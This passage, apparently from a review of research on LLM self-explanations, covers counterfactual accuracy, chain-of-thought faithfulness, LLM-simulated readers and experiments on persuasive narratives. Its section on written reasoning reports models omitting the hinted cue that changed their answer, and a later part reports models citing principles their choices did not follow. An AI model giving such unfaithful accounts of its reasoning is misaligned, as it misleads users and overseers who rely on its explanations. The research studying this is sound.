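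A counterfactual can flip the answer and still explain little. If an LLM refuses an applicant and reports that it would have approved a millionaire, it is probably right, but she learns nothing about where the limit is. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* uses its complete tables of feature values to find the smallest change that would have worked, *z\**, and compare it with the LLM's proposal, *z′*:

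$$\text{excess distance}=d(z,z')-d(z,z^{*})$$

The distance *d* between two records is the average difference across their features, each measured as a share of that feature's range. The income task has two features, age (from 17 to 96) and education. Suppose an LLM predicts a low income for a 30-year-old and would predict a high one from age 38, with education unchanged. If it proposes an age of 54, the distance is 0.15 to age 54 and 0.05 to age 38, so the excess is 0.10.

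When the prompt asked only for a counterfactual, the seven LLMs flipped their own answers 97% of the time on the income task, but the changes were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three tasks, with average excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When o3 had to change a house's features to raise its own price prediction above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with every feature at its maximum.

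When the prompt asked for the smallest possible change, the LLMs often proposed changes too small to alter the prediction. The success rate on the income task fell to 36%. o3's successful proposals were almost as small as possible, but only about 40% of its proposals succeeded. Across all LLMs and tasks, the proposal was exactly the smallest one in 15% of cases, up from 3%. Proposing too small a change is more harmful than proposing too large a change, since an applicant who made the suggested change would still be refused.

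Random variation doesn't account for the result, because 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed proposals on the income task failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. Difficulty in calculating distances can't fully account for it either, because o3 picked the nearest of four records correctly in all 1,000 trials. The LLM seems to make no attempt to predict its own answer. Thirty samples of written reasoning from a DeepSeek-R1 model contained careful comparisons of distance but no explicit check of whether the model itself would change its answer. The model often referred to the classifier as if it were another system. Telling it to predict its own answer raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

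All these LLMs are at least a generation old. But the tasks had at most four features, far fewer than a real loan application has.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Chain-of-thought reasoning can be misleading, even though the LLM writes it before giving its answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of this. Studies of this kind add a cue to the prompt that pushes the LLM towards one answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions the cue. For example, a bank could add "The branch manager expects a refusal" to an application that the LLM would otherwise approve. If the LLM then refuses and writes only about income and debts, its reasoning has left out the cue that changed its answer.

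Reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, have the same weakness. Chen, Benton and colleagues reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that such models could fail to mention a hint that had determined their answer.

These tests have become harder to use. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that they work only when the cues influence the model, and newer LLMs are influenced by them less often. If a model ignores the branch manager's line, the researcher has nothing to check. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it acknowledged that it had no workable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

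### Training models to describe their own computations

The usual training of LLMs rewards knowledge of the world and good answers, but does little to reward accurate self-description. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained for it directly in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They ran experiments on a model, turned the results into short written answers, and trained a copy of the model to produce those answers.

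One of their experiments used hints. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether the model's answer changed when they removed it. They then asked for a prediction of whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. In another experiment, they replaced some of the model's internal activations and asked how the output would change. The table shows how often the whole prediction about Qwen3-8B was right:

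| Model giving the explanation | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |

The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, though the researchers had arranged for the answer to change in about half of them. Training corrected most of this underprediction.

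Training Qwen to explain itself also worked better than training Llama to explain Qwen. Li and colleagues take this as support for the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model can use information about its own workings that an outside model can't easily get. But their third task suggests that similarity to the explained model matters most. Trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 at describing its internal features, while the slightly different Llama 3 8B scored 77. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 74 when the researchers first aligned its activations with the smaller model's, and 64 without this step.

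Other evidence goes against the hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a finding by Song and colleagues that models predict their own temperature setting no better than they predict other models'. Their apparent self-knowledge may therefore be general reasoning about how language models behave.

The trained copy also differs from the model it describes. Li and colleagues kept the original fixed, and training may have changed how the copy would answer. A bank that used this method would have to keep both versions and update the copy whenever it changed the original classifier. Since the training answers come from other interpretability methods, the copy can also learn those methods' mistakes.

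### Self-explanations that help predict behaviour

If self-explanations were only plausible stories, they shouldn't help anyone predict what the model does next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that they do help. A second LLM, the predictor, sees a case, the explained model's answer and a slightly different case, and has to guess the model's answer to the new case. It guesses once without the self-explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

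$$\text{normalized gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a normalized gain of 30%.

The researchers tested 18 LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, business and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped the predictor, with normalized gains from 11% to 36.5%. The result also held when the predictor read the model's written reasoning instead of the explanation meant for users. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar before-and-after test, which included human readers and also found the explanations useful.

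The explained models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so no explanation could have made the predictions perfect. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that even a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would reach a gain of 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so most of the shortfall from 100% has some other cause.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Explanations of moral choices were the least useful overall, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes predictions.

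The researchers also replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. These are the normalized gains for each family:

| Explained models | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

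The paper's headline finding is that models explain themselves better than other models do, and the differences are statistically significant. But about 90% of the benefit of an explanation remained when it came from a model with no access to the one being explained.

### How self-explanations can be both useful and unfaithful

That last comparison helps reconcile the findings. LLMs learn from similar text, so they mostly judge patients and loan applicants by similar common-sense rules. An explanation that states those rules will predict much of what an LLM does, whoever writes it. It will fail where the LLM departs from the rules, as when a hint changes its answer or it treats men and women differently. Tests with hidden cues measure only these departures, while the prediction test averages over many ordinary cases. The income data don't fully fit this account, because changes to education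 and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes to sex, race and age made little difference.

The tests also require different amounts of precision. Suppose an LLM refuses the loan applicant and cites her poor credit history and low income. That explanation could help a reader predict that the LLM will refuse similar people, even if it leaves out the branch manager's line. To name the smallest change that would have got her the loan, the LLM would also need to find the exact threshold at which its answer changes, which general rules about lending don't include.

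Even if an LLM's explanations are accurate on average, some can mislead individual applicants. If the LLM tells an applicant that a clean credit history would have been enough for approval, the bank can test this by submitting a copy of her application with a clean credit history in a new conversation. It should do so several times because the LLM's answers vary.

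## Language models as test readers, and an experiment with people

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a second LLM, in place of a human reader, read each explanation and guessed what the explained model would do next. Studies with people take time and money, and researchers often recruit whoever is available. The human readers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, for example, were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used LLMs regularly. An LLM can answer thousands of questions without recruitment or pay, so researchers now use LLMs to grade explanations and to simulate the people who would read them.

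### Rating an explanation and using it

Someone who rates an explanation gives an opinion of the text. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), the average clarity rating was 1.55 for SHAP charts alone and 3.28 when an LLM added an explanation suited to the context. Explingo's grader similarly scores a narrative's style. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), 14 LLMs rated explanations of recommendations on six qualities, in a test meant to help designers compare prototypes.

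In a task-based test, the reader must use the explanation to answer a question that has a correct answer. A common task measures simulatability, or how well a reader can predict the explained model's behaviour. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, adapted two versions from earlier work by Doshi-Velez and Kim. In forward simulation, the reader gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the output for an altered copy of the input.

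The difference matters for the loan narrative, which described a typical income as enough to make up for a poor credit history. A reader might give it the top rating for clarity, then wrongly predict that the bank's model would lend to the applicant if she had a typical income. A reader who had only the SHAP values and added income's share back to her score would correctly predict a refusal.

Hase and Bansal ran both kinds of test with 32 undergraduates, who gave 2,166 answers about two classifiers, one for film reviews and one for people's incomes. The students predicted each classifier's outputs before and after seeing explanations, so the change in accuracy measured what the explanations added. In the forward test, students saw explanations of different cases from those they were asked about, because a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, which would have revealed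 the answer. The researchers also used equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, so that students couldn't do well by working out the true label.

The experiment compared five explanation methods. LIME raised participants' accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, and a method that compares each input with a typical example raised their accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. None of the other 18 results was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20.

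The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. On the income data, a combination of four methods got 5.1 out of 7, one of the highest ratings, but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. On the film reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. That range includes both zero and a modest benefit, so the study doesn't prove that ratings are worthless.

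### How closely simulated readers match people

An LLM can stand in for people only if it reaches the same conclusions they do. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) by repeating an experiment by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne with seven LLMs as participants. The original experiment compared causal explanations of an AI system's output with counterfactual ones. Some participants judged whether a person had drunk too much alcohol to drive legally, which was a familiar question, and others judged whether a chemical was safe, which was an unfamiliar one.

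Each participant rated the explanations of 16 cases for helpfulness, predicted the system's output for 16 new cases, and said how confident they were in each prediction. For each task, the researchers tested whether the type of explanation mattered, whether familiarity mattered, and whether the two interacted, which gave nine conclusions to reproduce.

The best LLMs, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, matched six of the nine human conclusions. Every LLM did best on the prediction task, where Qwen matched all the human conclusions, and worst on confidence. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues suggest that an LLM's answer about its confidence is just the most probable reply and doesn't measure how certain it is. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 agreed with people more often than the 70-billion-parameter version, so a larger model isn't always a better match.

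LLMs can match people's conclusions more easily than the answers behind them. Qwen's average answers differed from people's on all three tasks, and its confidence ratings differed most. Agreement with the human conclusions also depended on how the researchers processed the answers. Averaging several runs brought the LLMs closer to those conclusions in 11 of 14 comparisons. Treating each run as a separate person seems more like a real study, but it worked less well, apparently because the variation between an LLM's runs is a poor substitute for the differences between people.

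This was one experiment with two types of explanation, and the published results may have been in the LLMs' training data. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) extends the approach to five studies and 14 LLMs. It also changes the test, because reproducing a statistical effect doesn't show which of several explanations is best, which is what a designer usually wants to know.

Results from neighbouring fields are less favourable. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found that bias and a lack of depth kept it from simulating them accurately. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls LLM-simulated users unreliable proxies for people in tests of AI agents. Simulated answers can also change with the persona in the prompt, the wording of the question and the order of the options, according to *Executable Human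 Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026).

LLMs that grade text are known to favour answers in certain positions in the prompt (position bias), longer answers (verbosity bias) and text from their own model family (self-preference). An LLM that both writes and grades narratives is therefore a poor guide to whether people will like them. *ConSim* (2025), which uses LLMs to compare concept-based explanations by simulatability, treats the results as an approximation that can justify a later study with people.

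### Five experiments with electricity forecasts

In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues used LLM readers to test whether good narratives are also useful. The narratives explained an XGBoost model that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks' consumption, the time of year and the number of public holidays. On 60 test weeks, the model's forecasts were off by an average of about 21 kilowatt-hours, compared with typical weekly consumption of about 177.

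GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a narrative for every forecast from the SHAP values, the features and the model's past accuracy. Narratives produced this way had scored 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for quality in an earlier study by the same team. The two LLMs then acted as readers. Their prompt described them as having a limited background in machine learning and asked them to answer a question about each forecast and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

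The five experiments produced 2,730 judgments. In four of them, the readers' accuracy with and without narratives was as follows:

| Task | Without | With | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 0.83 (0.47 to 1.48) |
| The same task, in the experiment with a control narrative | 45.0% | 47.9% | 1.24 (0.68 to 2.28) |
| Predict the effect of changing three features | 53.3% | 57.9% | 1.37 (0.79 to 2.37) |
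| Estimate the error after studying five solved examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 1.86 (0.75 to 4.61) |

In the first three rows, readers in both conditions had the SHAP values and the model's past accuracy, so the comparison isolates the effect of the narrative. In the last row, only the five solved examples came with narratives, not the new forecast. That experiment tested whether readers learn something general about the model from narratives.

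The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the odds ratio compares the odds with and without a narrative:

$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{p_{\text{with}}/(1-p_{\text{with}})}{p_{\text{without}}/(1-p_{\text{without}})}$$

A ratio of 1 means no effect. All four intervals include 1, so none of the experiments detected a benefit or a harm.

The small drop in the first row comes from replies whose confidence rating a program couldn't read, none of which counted as correct. There were 13 among the 120 replies without a narrative and 38 among the 240 with one. Without them, the share of correct replies is 46.7% without narratives and 46.5% with them.

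Three of the four experiments were also poor tests of usefulness, because the readers could barely do the task. They had to sort each error into one of four ranges, and 29 of the 60 errors were between 5% and 15%. Always choosing that range would have been right 48.3% of the time, more often than the readers were in either experiment on that task. In the experiment with solved examples, the same strategy would have been right 45.5% of the time.

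Lukassen and colleagues call estimating a forecast's error a test of forward simulatability. Their task differs from Hase and Bansal's definition because the reader already has the model's output and has to judge how wrong it is. SHAP values explain how a model reached a forecast but contain little information about the forecast's error, so even a perfectly clear narrative of those values might not help the reader estimate it.

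The fairest test was the counterfactual one. A program changed the three features with the largest SHAP values, and readers predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay within 5%. They beat the 46.7% score from always answering "rise". Narratives may also have helped them judge their own answers. With narratives, they were right 71% of the time when their confidence was 5 and 24% when it was 3, compared with 56% and 41% without narratives.

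### A narrative from the wrong week

Lukassen and colleagues tested whether any effect came from a narrative's content by giving readers a narrative written for a different week, which they call a placebo. Accuracy was 45.8% with the placebo, 47.9% with the right narrative and 45.0% with none.

Average confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Only the increase from 3.81 to 3.95 was statistically significant. The team concludes that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever the text contained. That goes further than the results allow. Failing to find a difference between the two kinds of narrative doesn't show that they had the same effect, and the two readers responded differently:

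| Average confidence | No narrative | Right week | Wrong week |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.62 | 3.90 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4o | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.09 |

DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose about three times as much with the right narrative as with the wrong one, while GPT-4o's rose only with the wrong one. A narrative from another week still describes the same household and the same model, and it may include correct advice about the usual size of the errors.

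### Why wide intervals don't rule out an effect

When an interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect, but also with the other effects in the interval. Suppose a reader would answer a question correctly half the time without a narrative. In the counterfactual experiment, the interval of 0.79 to 2.37 means that a narrative might lower that chance to 44% or raise it to 70%, a difference that would matter to a bank. In the experiment with solved examples, the range is even wider, from 43% to 82%.

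Showing that an effect is absent, or too small to matter, requires an interval that contains only negligible effects. Lukassen and colleagues treated any odds ratio between 0.84 and 1.20 as practically no effect, and they would have concluded that the narratives had practically no effect if at least 95% of the estimated probability had fallen in that range. For the genuine narratives, between 13% and 35% did. They nevertheless write in their abstract that the narratives "do not improve task accuracy on any of the five tasks". The evidence supports a weaker claim, that they found no improvement but could have missed a moderate one.

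The 2,730 judgments came from two LLMs answering repeatedly about the same 60 weeks, and some weeks were much harder than others. More judgments of the same kind would therefore not necessarily solve the problem. Narrower intervals would require more weeks, and a conclusion about LLMs in general would require more than two LLMs.

### Forecasts from impossible data

The last of the five experiments did find a harmful effect. The researchers altered the recorded consumption of the previous seven weeks, making it far too low in the cold months and far too high in the warm ones. They then reran the model and SHAP and had the LLMs write new narratives. These could describe the SHAP values faithfully even though the forecasts rested on false data. Readers then judged whether each forecast was reliable.

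| Correct judgments | No narrative | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks (reliable) | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Altered weeks (unreliable) | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Altered weeks, DeepSeek-R1 only | 55.0% | 29.2% |
| Altered weeks, GPT-4o only | 5.0% | 0.8% |

The readers spotted half as many unreliable forecasts when they were given narratives. Nearly all of the drop came from DeepSeek-R1, because GPT-4o trusted almost every forecast with or without a narrative. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the narratives made strange data sound sensible. They had thought the LLMs might use their general knowledge to point out that a French household doesn't use so little electricity in winter, but the LLMs explained the forecasts as if nothing were wrong.

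The results also fit a simpler explanation, that narratives made readers trust every forecast more. By the paper's estimates, a narrative multiplied the odds of a reader answering "reliable" by about 3.3 for ordinary weeks and 3.1 for altered ones. Readers may have told the two kinds of week apart about as well as before, but become less willing to call any forecast unreliable. The harm to someone relying on the forecasts is the same, but the remedy might differ, since a reminder that some of the data may be faulty could help a reader who has become too trusting.

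A program that compared the most recent week's figure with the normal range would have flagged every altered week without an LLM, because the altered figure was about 20% below the lowest value on record or 20% above the highest. Lukassen and colleagues recommend placing a separate warning of this kind before the narrative.

### What LLM readers cannot show about people

Lukassen and colleagues describe their results as analogues of human behaviour. They borrow explanations from psychology, such as the idea that people treat fluent writing as a sign of credibility, but an experiment on LLMs can't show that this happens in people. They think people may be even more easily misled. They also cite Bombassei De Bona and colleagues for the view that LLM judges are less reliable at checking numbers, though the judges' clearest weakness in that study was in assessing confidence.

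The opposite is possible for the accuracy results. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 can read a table of SHAP values directly, so a narrative that restates the table may give them no new information, although someone who has never heard of SHAP values might learn a great deal from it. SHAPstories did help lay readers recognise the main reasons for a credit score. An LLM instructed to act as if it knew little about machine learning still has the knowledge, so it is unsuitable for testing whether prose helps people who lack it.

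### An experiment with 320 people

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested people's decisions directly in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They registered their hypotheses before the experiment, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. They recruited 320 participants online, and each made 20 decisions, either about whether a student would pass a course or about whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year.

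GPT-4o both made the predictions and wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it a description of the person and told it to answer first and then explain. It was explaining its own answers, without a separate model or SHAP values, and nobody checked whether the explanations matched its actual reasons. The experiment therefore can't show whether narratives of SHAP values help people decide.

One group for each dataset saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw an explanation, in one of three styles:

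- **Neutral:** the prompt simply asked for an explanation.
- **Low persuasion:** the prompt asked for "a persuasive style".
- **Extreme persuasion:** the prompt asked for "a propaganda and logical fallacies style".

The extreme version was sometimes absurd, as when it described one woman as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph" and called her 28-hour working week a strategic choice. The researchers kept only cases for which GPT-4o gave the same answer under all three prompts, so everyone who saw a given case got the same prediction. In the larger set these cases came from, GPT-4o predicted correctly about 67% to 69% of the time for students and 72% to 76% for incomes.

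Participants could see the person's details throughout. After each decision, they rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and learned whether they had been right.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (*p* = 0.44), although Marusich and colleagues had expected it to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. The type of explanation accounted for about 1% of the variation in accuracy that remained after controlling for the dataset. Any effect was therefore probably small, but neither result proves there was none.

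Reliance, the share of decisions that followed GPT-4o's prediction, was significantly higher with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The increase with mildly persuasive explanations fell just short of significance. Reliance dropped back when the style was extreme, perhaps because people found the propaganda unconvincing. The researchers had predicted that reliance would rise steadily with persuasiveness.

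More reliance on a predictor that is usually right ought to improve accuracy. An exploratory analysis, which the team had not registered in advance, suggests why it didn't. People followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones in every condition, but much of the extra reliance in the explanation groups was on incorrect predictions. Suppose GPT-4o is right in 70 of 100 cases:

| | Prediction alone | With explanation |
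|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions followed | 85% | 88% |
| Incorrect predictions followed | 60% | 67% |
| Overall reliance | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy of the person's decisions | 71.5% | 71.5% |

In this invented example, the explanation leads the person to accept about two more correct predictions and two more incorrect ones, so the effects on accuracy cancel out. In the conversational loan study, explanations also increased agreement with the model without significantly improving accuracy.

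Explanations also had no clear effect on calibration, here meaning how closely people's confidence followed their accuracy. Confidence followed accuracy more closely for incomes than for students, whatever the style of explanation.

Response times differed between the conditions, mainly because people took longest with extreme persuasion, though their times in that condition varied widely. The recorded times understate how long people spent on each explanation, because the text appeared word by word and the timer started only once it was complete. At the average speed the researchers set, 160 words would take about ten seconds to appear, a wait that people who saw only the prediction didn't have.

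In another exploratory comparison, 24 of 80 participants shown the prediction alone made more accurate decisions than GPT-4o's predictions, compared with 25 shown neutral explanations, 18 shown low-persuasion explanations and 19 shown extreme-persuasion explanations. The differences were not significant.

GPT-4o was already out of date when the researchers finished collecting data. They gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found similar differences between the styles. This is some reason to expect that people would respond similarly to the newer texts, but the researchers did not test that.

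### What the two studies support together

Neither study found that fluent explanations made decisions more accurate, and both found signs that they increased trust in wrong predictions. The studies used different readers, explanations and tasks, so this pattern is less likely to come from a peculiarity of one design. These results are a good reason not to treat high ratings for clarity or persuasiveness as evidence that a narrative is useful.

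Lukassen and colleagues tested narratives of SHAP values on LLMs, and Marusich and colleagues tested an LLM's self-explanations on people, so neither study shows how well such narratives work for people. A direct test for the bank would give loan officers the model's prediction alone, with SHAP values, or with a narrative of those values. It would use applications with known outcomes, including some the model got wrong, and measure how often the officers noticed the errors.

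### When explanations have improved decisions

Explanations have helped people in some experiments but not in others. Marusich and colleagues cite a mushroom-picking experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues in which explainable AI improved people's decisions, but they also cite a meta-analysis that found explanations often add nothing to the AI's prediction alone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one, all three kinds of explanation reliably helped people detect deception, but in the other, explanations did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative.

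The reanalysis attributes the difference to what people could already work out for themselves. An explanation can improve a decision only if it contains relevant information that the person would not otherwise have used. When people judged whether texts were positive or negative, the explanations contained little such information. The paper recommends first observing how people decide without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they miss.

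By that standard, the narratives about students added little, because participants could already see each student's absences and study hours, and GPT-4o mostly repeated them with a favourable or unfavourable comment. A warning that the model being explained often misjudges similar cases, which TalkToModel can provide, might add more.

Researchers can also train an LLM to write explanations that lead to better decisions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which 693 people judged whether texts were written by a person or an AI, with explanations from one of four systems. The experiment measures success by correct decisions instead of ratings. All four groups received explanations, so comparing them can show which system's explanations work best, but not whether people would have done just as well without any. In a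 pilot study, the explanations from some systems seemed to push people towards judging texts to be human-written. This would improve accuracy on human-written texts and reduce it on AI-written ones, so the researchers analysed the two kinds separately.
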